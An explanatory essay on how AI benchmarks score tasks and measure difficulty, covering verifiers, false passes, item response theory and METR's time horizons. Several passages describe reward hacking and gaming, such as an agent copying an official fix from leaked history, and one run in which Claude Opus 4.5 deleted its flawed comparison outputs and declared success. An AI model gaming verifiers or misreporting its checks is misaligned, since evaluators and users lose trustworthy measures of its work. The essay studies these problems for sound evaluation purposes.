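# Ill-defined task difficulty and the exploitability of AI benchmarks

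## How a benchmark turns a piece of work into a score

An AI benchmark is a standardized test made up of a fixed set of tasks and a way of grading what a model does with them. Companies report benchmark results with each new model, and researchers use them to track progress from year to year. The results can also affect a whole field, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. On a 1987 speech recognition benchmark from the US military's research agency, the most advanced AI of the day failed to beat simple statistical methods, which contributed to decades of scarce funding. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, set off the deep learning boom.

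The usefulness of a score depends on the tasks behind it, especially how hard they are and whether a model can earn points without doing the work. Both are surprisingly difficult to determine. An author can make a task look hard just by leaving out information the solver needs, and a vague task often allows answers that satisfy only the grading criteria.

Terminal-Bench, for example, tests agents, which are language models connected to software (a "harness") that lets them run commands, read the results and continue until they signal that the job is done. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in 16 categories, including security, scientific computing and games. Each task has four parts, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The instruction describes the goal in plain language. The environment is a container, a sealed-off software version of a small computer with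 the necessary files on it. A suite of tests checks the result, and a reference solution written by the task's author shows one way to achieve the goal.

The tests are a kind of verifier, the general term for any program, test suite or judge that decides whether a result passes. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, the reference solution proves that the task can be solved and that the verifier accepts a working solution. The agent gets the instruction and the environment but sees neither the reference solution nor the verifier. The harness copies the tests in only after the agent has finished. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) draws on months of reviewing Terminal-Bench submissions and gives the rule that any result that satisfies the instruction should pass the tests.

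### One task from start to finish

The Terminal-Bench task query-optimize provides a large database of English words and their meanings, and a file containing a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. The query works but takes about five minutes to run. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instruction, which is to make the query as efficient as possible, keep its output the same, and save the new version in a named file as one query without comments.

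They also compare two runs by Claude Opus 4.5. In both, the agent produced a faster query and reported that its own check had succeeded. In the run that passed, the agent let the original query finish, which took five minutes and three seconds, then compared the old output with the new and found no difference.

In the failed run, the agent gave up on the original query twice, the second time after five minutes and two seconds. It then copied the database, added indexes (lookup tables that speed up searches) to the copy, and ran the original query there. Comparing outputs this way proved little, because the query returns only 500 rows, and when rows tie in the sort order, adding indexes may change which of them are returned. The agent deleted the copy and both outputs, and declared success.

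The verifier then runs the agent's query, measures the runtime and passes the query if the runtime falls below a threshold, as *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) describes. Such a threshold is the task's bar, the level of quality a result must reach. The instruction doesn't give this number, so an agent has to guess how fast is fast enough or make the query as fast as it can. After comparing each runtime with the bar, the verifier discards it and records only a 1 for one run and a 0 for the other, so a query that barely passes counts as much as one that runs ten times faster.

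The benchmark score is the average of these ones and zeros. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports an experiment on 36 of the 89 tasks in which an agent built on GPT-5.5 solved 21, for a score of 58.33%. The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, so careful evaluators run each task several times and then have to choose what to report. If an agent passes a task in 75% of its runs, it has a 98% chance of passing at least once in three runs and a 42% chance of passing all three. All three percentages are accurate for the same agent. The score also depends on the harness. Kwok and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 74.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one harness and 62.9% with another, so strictly speaking the score measures the model and harness together.

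### When the verdict is wrong

Writing a verifier is the hard part of building a benchmark. Dong and colleagues note that the builders of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software, spent twice as much effort per task on the verifier as on the task itself. Verifiers are hard to write partly because they often rely on indirect evidence. Bercovich wrote a task in which the agent had to install Windows XP inside a virtual machine. To check the result, the tests searched the virtual disk for the digital fingerprints of 12 Windows files, compared a screenshot with pictures of the login screen, and looked for an account image that exists only if the setup scripts ran. This verifier is thorough by the standards of the field, but it never tries to use the installed system.

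A false pass is a result that the verifier accepts although it does not achieve the task's purpose. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, has produced many false passes. An agent writes a patch, and the verifier runs the project's tests. When other researchers strengthened those tests, the new versions rejected 17.7% of the median leading agent's passing patches, by Dong and colleagues' count.

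The opposite error is a false fail, where the verifier rejects a result that satisfies the instruction. Anthropic describes the simplest kind, from an audit of Terminal-Bench. The instruction calls for a script without specifying a location, but the tests check only one location, so an agent that saves the script elsewhere fails. In an audit of OSWorld, about one in six failed runs were false fails.

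Some results are hard to label as right or wrong. In a simulated airline booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better deal than the task's author had foreseen. The verifier marked the run as failed. Anthropic regards this as a limitation of the test, but the airline might also have considered the run a failure.

Gaming means raising a benchmark score without the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model itself does this by satisfying the verifier without doing the task. For example, if the environment for a bug-fixing task mistakenly includes the project's later history, the agent can look up the official fix and copy it. Contamination means that the tasks or their solutions were already in the model's training data, so the model can benefit without doing anything illicit during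 the test. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from popular public projects, so a model may have read the fixes before anyone tested it.

When no program can check a result, such as an essay or a research report, benchmark authors turn to an LLM judge, a language model that serves as the verifier. Its scores can hide important differences. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the two query-optimize runs 100 times on a scale from 1 to 5. The runs tied in 88 comparisons, and the correct run scored higher in the other 12. The judge's written reasoning reliably mentioned the flawed check, but so mildly that the difference usually disappeared when the score had to be a whole number. When the researchers instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, there were no ties. The correct run then won 69 times out of 100, and 77 times on a finer scale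 of 20 steps. Even on the finer scale, the judge preferred the wrong run 23 times, which is too often for a reliable verifier. The rules for the third version of Terminal-Bench allow LLM judges only in rare cases, and only if the author can show that the judge practically never errs.

### The same tasks train the models

Developers use the same kind of task both to test finished models and to train new ones through reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describe the training procedure. The model attempts a task, an automatic verifier scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's internal weights to make successful strategies more likely. The cycle then repeats with another task.

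GRPO, a widely used training method, compares several attempts at the same task. If a model makes eight attempts and two pass, the average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below it. The simplest form of GRPO uses these differences directly to push the model toward what it did in the two passing attempts and away from what it did in the other six. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

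Trainers therefore want tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Trainers also worry that a task the model never solves may be impossible.

Training tasks and benchmark tasks both need only an instruction, an environment and a verifier, and the same task can serve as either. One employee of a company that builds such environments estimated that requests for training tasks outnumber requests for benchmark tasks by ten or twenty to one. Some training tasks closely resemble those in well-known benchmarks, down to the failing tests that a patch has to make pass. A high score can therefore reflect general ability or long practice at this type of task, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

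A faulty verifier also does more damage in training than in a benchmark, where a false pass inflates the score. In training, a false pass rewards the trick that produced it, so the model becomes more likely to use that trick again. This is reward hacking, which NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines as models converging during reinforcement learning on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task.

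### The classic recipe and how models outgrew it

For years, the standard reasoning benchmark was much simpler than agent benchmarks with containers and test suites. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes its tasks as text-only, easy to grade, and doable by human experts within several hours. This design was appealing because text needs no environment and easily graded answers need only a minimal verifier.

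Epoch AI's main example is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which appeared in late 2023. It consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Its creators tested whether the questions were "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that skilled people from outside the relevant field, with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question on average, got 34% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognized. The best model at the time scored 39%.

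Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not. Vals AI, a company that tests models, shows a typical question on its *GPQA Diamond* results page: Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds; which of four energy differences would allow a physicist to tell them apart? A state this brief has a slightly blurred energy, and the difference must be larger than the blur. For the shorter-lived state, the blur is somewhat less than 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and only one of the options, 10⁻⁴, exceeds that. The model may reason at any length, but the verifier only searches the reply for a phrase such as "answer is (C)" and compares the letter with the right one.

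*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that models passed the experts' range within roughly a year of GPQA's construction. On September 1, 2026, the best model in Vals AI's ranking of GPQA Diamond scored 95.45% and the tenth best scored 93.18%, a difference of four or five answers on 198 questions. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the top models' scores are clustered near the maximum and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models.

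GPQA took longer to saturate than many benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that evaluations meant to stay challenging for years now saturate in months. Epoch AI considers this whole method of building benchmarks obsolete and proposes that benchmark authors drop at least one of its components.

Answering a question about quantum states and speeding up a slow database query are very different tasks, but both raise the same three questions. The first is whether a task is hard because of the subject, the solver, the standard for passing, or something the author forgot to write down. The second is when vagueness in a task allows a model to game it. The third is how a measure can stay informative as the best models approach its limit.

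## Difficulty depends on the solver, the bar and the conditions

The simplest definition of a hard task is one that models fail, and applying it requires only a table of results. *DARE* (2026), a study of software repair tasks, defines a task's difficulty as the share of agents attempting it that fail, so a task that 90 out of 100 agents fail has a difficulty of 0.9. But very different kinds of task can have the same score.

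A broken task, such as one whose tests look for a file in the wrong place, can easily have a high failure rate. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 tasks that no agent has honestly passed. They are all equally hard by failure rate, which doesn't show whether the agents lacked an ability or the task was faulty. The study also covers 555 submissions that were not accepted into the benchmark. Agents failed many of them, but reviewers rejected them for ambiguity, defective verifiers or results that varied from run to run.

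Trick questions also produce high failure rates. Bercovich describes tasks with "clerical difficulty", where much of the instruction explains how to format the output. An agent can get every calculation right and still fail because it wrote a dollar sign in a field where the tests expected a plain number. Models should follow formatting rules, but a system administration benchmark is supposed to measure skill at system administration.

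Even a fair task can be hard for one solver and trivial for another. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days. But it can get completely stuck in an interactive terminal program that fills the screen and waits for keystrokes. Bercovich saw GPT-5 open a file in nano, a text editor that beginners learn in a minute, and get no further. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found the same unevenness in ordinary desktop work. Tasks that were harder for people were generally harder for agents too, but most of the tasks that people found easy were still hard for agents, because those tasks required close attention to the screen and well-timed actions.

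### Item response theory

Designers of school and university exams ran into this problem long before AI researchers did. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply the two-parameter version to language models:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

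P is the probability that a particular model passes a particular task. The model's ability is θ (theta), and the task's difficulty is b, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and P is 50%, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which a model passes half the time. The task's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises with ability. A model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty passes 73% of the time if a is 1 and 88% of the time if a is 2.

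Nobody can observe θ, a and b directly, so a program searches for the values that best fit a table of passes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each task. Hofmann and colleagues used the results of 102 models.

The method can assign different difficulties to tasks with the same failure rate. In an example from *RIDE* (2025), 37.14% of models answered each of two questions correctly, but the estimated difficulties were 0.599 and 0.778. Four strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, had solved the first question and missed the second. Separating such tasks depends on letting *a* vary. The simplest version of the theory fixes *a* at 1 for every task, and if every model attempts every task, it ranks the tasks in the same order as their failure rates.

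In this theory, a task's information, or how much one result reveals about a model's ability, is a²P(1−P). It is largest, at 0.25a², when the model has a 50% chance of passing. It falls to 0.0475a² at a 95% pass rate and 0.0099a² at 99%, because a pass that was almost certain beforehand barely changes the estimate of the model's ability. About 25 tasks at a 99% pass rate give as much information as one task at 50%.

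The uncertainty of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. When a = 1, a hundred tasks with a 50% pass rate give an uncertainty of about 0.2 units. A hundred tasks with a 99% pass rate give an uncertainty of about 1 unit, and a difference in ability of that size is enough to change a pass rate from 50% to 73%. The formula is symmetrical, so a task with a 1% pass rate is as uninformative as one with a 99% pass rate. Trainers avoid tasks at both extremes for a similar reason.

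No fixed set of tasks is best for every model. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model improving through 50 stages of training and found that the most informative questions shifted from the very easy to the very difficult. When they chose questions to suit each model's current level, they got steadier and more predictive results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, with one fiftieth of the questions.

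*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a benchmark has no tasks within some range of difficulty, a model can improve throughout that range without any change in its score, no matter how often evaluators repeat the test. The paper also estimates task difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks. In ten of them, the tasks were far from evenly spread, so the average score mostly reflected performance at the difficulty levels where tasks were concentrated.

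### Whose difficulty is it?

The scale has no natural zero. If an analyst adds 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the differences stay the same, and so do the predictions. Analysts therefore tie the scale to the models in their table, often by setting the average ability to zero. If they later add twenty stronger models and set the new average to zero, the same task gets a lower difficulty, even though the task hasn't changed.

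For human exams this is a minor problem, because the adult population hardly changes from year to year. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that AI models change so quickly that analysts would have to reconsider such results with each new generation. Some estimates are unreliable even within one generation. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when discrimination is close to zero, calculating the difficulty means dividing by a number close to zero, so tiny changes in the data can change the result enormously.

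A task that is hard for one generation of models may not be hard for the next, but the ranking of tasks by difficulty is much more stable and often carries over. In *DARE*, failure rates fell as agents improved, but the ranking of tasks hardly changed between earlier and later agents, with a correlation of 0.921, where 1 means the same order. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports similar stability for 1,000 questions and 122 models, even after leaving out each developer's models in turn.

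This stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because the solvers compared are all language models, which tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Broken tasks also contribute to the stability, since a test that checks the wrong place will fail agents of every generation.

### Hard or broken?

The two-parameter model cannot distinguish a hard task from a broken one, because neither parameter represents a mistake in the task. If the answer key to a multiple-choice question is wrong, the verifier rejects the true answers that strong models give, while weak models sometimes pick the official answer by luck. The pass rate then falls as ability rises. But in the model of Hofmann and colleagues, the discrimination parameter, a, is always positive, so pass rates can only rise with ability. Fitting the model therefore gives the question an extremely high difficulty or a discrimination near zero.

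Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, deal with this by adding a floor parameter for lucky guesses and a ceiling parameter, the probability that even an arbitrarily strong model would match the official answer. For each question, they ask whether a ceiling of 100% or zero better explains the results. They tried this with 114 models on about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. One flagged question was about business etiquette in Japan, and its official best answer included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong answer key.

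That hit rate is impressive, but the check was not fully independent. GPT-5.4 labeled answer keys as wrong by combining the outputs of several strong models, and disagreement among strong models also made a question suspicious in the first place. Land and Bikel acknowledge that a low ceiling can also mean a question is too hard for even the best models.

The method needs variation in the results. Before fitting, Land and Bikel had to remove the questions on which all the generative models gave the same answer. For the 125 unsolved Terminal-Bench tasks, the table contains only failures, so no formula can determine why the agents failed. A benchmark for the strongest models needs tasks like these, so someone has to read them and look at what the agents did. Bercovich runs a task five times, looks for what the failures have in common, and asks whether the agents failed because the task was hard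 or because it was unfair.

### Difficulty as a list of demands

A rival approach measures difficulty by what the task requires, which a reader can judge before anyone attempts it. In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Zhou and colleagues rate each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. On the quantitative reasoning scale, simple arithmetic gets a low rating and an Olympiad-level proof a high one. A separate scale records how hard the answer is to guess. The full set has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

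GPT-4o did the rating. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of a human panel, at 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Roughly speaking, a question is at level 3 if a group needs 1,000 people for a 95% chance that at least one of them will get it right. Each further level multiplies the size of the group by ten.

To measure a model's logical reasoning, the researchers use only the questions where no other demand is rated higher than logic. They plot the model's success rate at each level of logical demand and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* notes that a model's score stays the same when other models join the comparison, because the calculation uses only that model's results. Difficulty is still defined relative to a population, but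 the method replaces a changing population of AI models with a fairly stable one of people.

The profiles help explain some contradictory findings. Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the study, reports in its summary, *ADeLe*, that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another because the two tests demand very different amounts of reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, training a separate program for each of 15 models. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The average AUROC was 0.838 for questions similar to those in training, 0.811 for new kinds of task and 0.747 for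 new benchmarks.

They also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Predictions based on this rating alone reached 0.729 on familiar material and 0.699 on new benchmarks. The 18 scales clearly improve on this, but more than half of the improvement disappears on new benchmarks, where predictions would be most useful. Microsoft's summary gives an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably the study's AUROC of 0.881 for GPT-4o on familiar material, and AUROC is not the share of correct predictions.

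A further test shows that much of a question's difficulty lies outside its subject. Zhou and colleagues made predictions from only three ratings: how unusual the question is, how long it takes, and how hard it is to guess. The predictions scored 0.742 on familiar material, slightly better than GPT-4o's overall impression of difficulty.

Authors who generate tasks with a program can control how demanding they are. *Anchor* (2026) describes 300 tasks in business planning software, in which an agent has to schedule production and order parts. The generator makes a task harder by adding more orders, suppliers and constraints. Agents that worked by writing code solved 70.5% of the easy tasks and 22.3% of the hard ones at least once in five attempts. For agents that used a browser, the figures were 46.5% and 7.7%. The added demands therefore made the tasks harder, as intended, but the agents' tools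 also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of the tasks by writing code, 44.3% through a browser and 38.3% by operating the whole desktop. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude when both wrote code, but worse when both had to use a graphical interface.

### Predicting difficulty without running the task

Running agents on long tasks is expensive, so benchmark authors want to know in advance which candidate tasks will be hard. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) collected 415,470 results from 17 agent benchmarks. Their main analysis covers 5,230 tasks and 497 combinations of model and harness. They first estimated each task's difficulty from the results, using item response theory with the discrimination parameter *a* fixed at 1. Few agents had attempted every task, and even this simple model corrects for which agents attempted each one.

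Then they tried to predict these difficulties from the task descriptions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out some reasoning about each task from its description, and used small open models to measure how predictable each successive word was, on the idea that hard tasks lead to less predictable text. The full system combined these measurements with other features, such as the structure of the description. They estimate that it processes about one twenty-fifth as much text as running every task ten times.

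The system's predictions were modestly accurate. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of difficulty (where 0 means no relationship) was 0.399 within benchmarks it already knew and 0.225 on benchmarks it had never seen. Predictions based only on the length of the description had a correlation of about 0.1. In a related test, the system correctly picked the harder of two tasks about 68% of the time in familiar benchmarks and 60% in new ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

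Earlier work had judged such predictions by AUC (also called AUROC), and Krsteski and Meyer show why this can mislead. They calculated that a predictor that gave every task the same difficulty would still have an AUC of 0.715. AUC compares a successful attempt by one agent with a failed attempt by another, and the successful agent is usually the stronger of the two, so a predictor can get many comparisons right using only information about the agents. A predictor that gave each task the average difficulty of its benchmark would score 0.806, although it couldn't rank any two tasks in the same benchmark. The objection doesn't apply to Zhou and colleagues, who trained and scored a separate predictor for each model, so that a constant guess would score only 0.5.

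Krsteski and Meyer also suggest a way to find broken tasks. If agents find a task much harder than its description implies, something may be wrong with it, and if they find it much easier, they may have seen the solution in training. Krsteski and Meyer give two examples from SWE-bench Verified, both of which OpenAI had already flagged in an audit. In one, the instruction lacked necessary information, and the task was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. In the other, OpenAI suspected contamination, and the task was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. But the predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both tasks, so the method distinguished them only by how often agents had failed, which a simple failure rate would have shown. The idea is sensible, but it needs better predictions.

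### A difficulty for every bar

So far every task has had a single standard for passing. An open-ended task such as "make this program faster" has no such standard until someone chooses one, and each choice creates a task with its own difficulty. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to speed up complete applications, reports how often each agent produced a correct program that reached various speeds:

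| Bar | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times faster | 100% | 84.4% | 75.0% |
| 2 times faster | 71.9% | 68.8% | 53.1% |
| 5 times faster | 34.4% | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| 10 times faster | 12.5% | 15.6% | 9.4% |

Sonnet 5.5 solves every program in the set at the lowest bar but fails most of them at the highest. The models' ranking also changes with the bar, as Sonnet leads Opus at 1.25, ties with it at 5 and trails it at 10. If the set contains 32 programs, as the percentages suggest, the gap at 10 is a single program.

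Many benchmarks take their bar from a human's result. *GSO* (2025) required agents to achieve 95% of a human programmer's speed-up. Every model tested passed less than 5% of the time, and success rates were higher at lower thresholds. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the bar for full credit is the speed-up of the reference solution. Of the steps that missed full credit, 88.2% produced correct output but were too slow. The difficulty of those steps depended largely on how well the reference solution had been optimized.

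Time and computing resources also change the difficulty. Bercovich's task of installing Windows XP had a limit of two hours, and the installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes. With a limit of 20 minutes, no solver could have passed. Bercovich also warns that when memory or processing power is deliberately limited, a task can pass on one system and fail on another, almost identical one. He considers such limits unfair if the instruction doesn't mention them.

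A claim that a task is hard is incomplete until it names the solver, the bar, the time allowed and the tools. All four are easy to state for a speed-up. For example, "Claude Opus 5.5 rarely makes these applications ten times faster" is precise once the time limit, the machine and the harness are added. Raising the bar never makes a speed-up task easier, because a program that runs ten times faster also runs twice as fast. A high enough bar makes the task impossible. A program that has to read a large file can't finish before the disk has delivered it, so a task that requires it to finish sooner is broken rather than hard.

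An unsolved mathematical problem has a clear bar, but the other conditions are vague. A proof either holds or it doesn't, and a computer can check a formal proof. But "unsolved" means only that the people who have tried the problem failed in the time they gave it, and they could be two mathematicians over a summer or hundreds over a century. Because every attempt has failed, item response theory can give only a minimum difficulty. If the conjecture is false, nobody can prove it, and the failures look the same as they would for a true conjecture with a very difficult proof. Asking for a proof or a disproof removes most of that problem. The tools matter most once somebody has published a solution, because a solver with web access can then look it up.

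Writing a short story presents the opposite problem, because the writer, the deadline and the tools are easy to specify but the bar is not. The task is trivial for current models if any coherent story passes, but if the story has to be excellent, its difficulty depends on who judges it. Meeting a high speed-up target also meets every lower one, whereas a story that satisfies a demanding editor may bore an easygoing one, so readers' standards don't fit on a single scale from easy to hard. A benchmark author can still set a bar, for instance by asking ten named editors to compare the story with a published one, without knowing which is which, and requiring that seven prefer the new story. They can then measure how hard it is to satisfy those ten editors, but choosing different editors would change the task.

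## Human time as a measure of difficulty

Item response theory puts models and tasks on one scale, but its units mean nothing outside the table of results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do the task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. No ordinary benchmark could compare models this far apart, because the weakest would fail nearly every task or the strongest would pass them all.

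A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people three hours, not to how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From human attempts to a horizon

Version 1.1 of the test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are questions that a programmer answers in seconds. One task, which takes a person about eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing code for a graphics chip. One of the longest takes about 30 hours and is to fix the software that steers a four-wheeled robot when its wheels slip.

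To measure these times, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians, reports that about four people typically attempt each task.

METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n values. Suppose three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth gives up. The geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70 because one slow person raises it more. For 29% of its tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate.

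Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P is the probability that the agent passes a task, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same shape as the two-parameter model of item response theory, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But here the difficulty comes from timing people, so it stays the same when new models arrive. Because of the logarithm, lengthening a task from 10 to 20 minutes reduces the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from 10 to 20 hours.

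Suppose an agent makes ten runs at each of three task lengths. It passes eight runs at 15 minutes, five at one hour and two at four hours. A curve with h = 1 hour and β = 1 fits all three results exactly, so the 50% horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes.

Real success rates can fall more gradually as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only a little over one hour. Neither number is much help for work that has to be right nearly every time. METR does not estimate a 99% horizon, which would require about 300 very different tasks at each length. If even a few broken tasks capped every model's score at 98%, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

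Tasks that take people equally long can differ a great deal in difficulty for a model. A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean that an agent passes every task half the time, or that it always passes half of them and always fails the rest. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, falls between the two. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passes about a third, always fails about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task all passed or all failed, whereas a formula that uses only human time and treats runs as independent predicts about 60%.

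### Are longer tasks harder for models?

The time horizon rests on the premise that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This is broadly true of METR's suite. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and compared it with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases that look the same on METR's chart.

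Replacing METR's straight-line relationship with a curve that could bend improved predictions on unseen tasks and considerably changed the horizons of several models from the GPT-4 era. Each model's estimated ability can also be plotted without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these values were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

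The difficulty that a time label indicates also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. Longer tasks could still be harder within each kind of work, so these differences are compatible with the premise. But an hour of human time does not correspond to a fixed amount of difficulty, and a horizon is meaningless unless the type of task is specified.

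Results from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, challenge the premise more directly. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price did not correlate with a model's success rate. METR has no explanation for this. However, price is an imperfect substitute for time, because a client may pay extra for urgency or misjudge the work. This result alone therefore doesn't refute the premise.

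Studies that used human time directly have also found exceptions. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own test on video understanding, where human time correlated only weakly with model success, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human time is therefore well supported as a measure of difficulty for self-contained technical tasks with automatic verifiers, but doubtful for much other work. Even in software, agents do worse when tasks are messier and when people review the whole result.

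### What counts as one task

METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Without this rule, an author could make a task seem very hard, as measured in hours, by stringing many short ones together. By METR's definition, 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching ten million words for a few hidden facts isn't a long task either, because many people, or many copies of a model, could each search a part. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

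Without this rule, a benchmark meant to measure performance on long tasks could instead test for perfection. If a "1,000-hour task" consists of 1,000 one-hour problems, a model that solves each problem 99% of the time has less than a one in 20,000 chance of solving them all. An all-or-nothing verifier would almost certainly mark the task as failed, even though the model is excellent at every problem in it.

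The rule is clearest at the extremes, but most large projects are somewhere in the middle. A team writing new software, for example, can divide up the work but then has to make the parts fit together. How many hours such a project counts for depends on how much of the work is connected, which is a matter of judgement.

### At the end of the scale

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks on which the model usually succeeds and longer tasks on which it usually fails. Version 1.1 has few tasks long enough for the strongest models to usually fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, of which only five have measured human times and the rest have estimates. Only five tasks in the suite last 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and none exceeds 30 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Claude Mythos Preview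 was the first model to reach that range, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

The problem was already visible with Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR produces such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and runs, fitting the curve to each sample, and measuring how much the horizon varies.

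Another invented example shows why the upper limit is so high. An agent makes ten runs at each of three task lengths and passes nine at one hour, eight at four hours and seven at 16 hours. Its success rate never drops to 50%, so the horizon depends on extending the curve beyond the data. The best fit crosses 50% at about 90 hours. If the agent passed eight of the 16-hour runs instead of seven, the horizon would rise to about 2,000 hours. For the weaker agent in the earlier example, one more pass on the longest tasks would have raised the horizon only from 60 to 73 minutes.

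METR's Joel Becker described the same sensitivity in an interview with Lee. He said that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours, the figure he remembered, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

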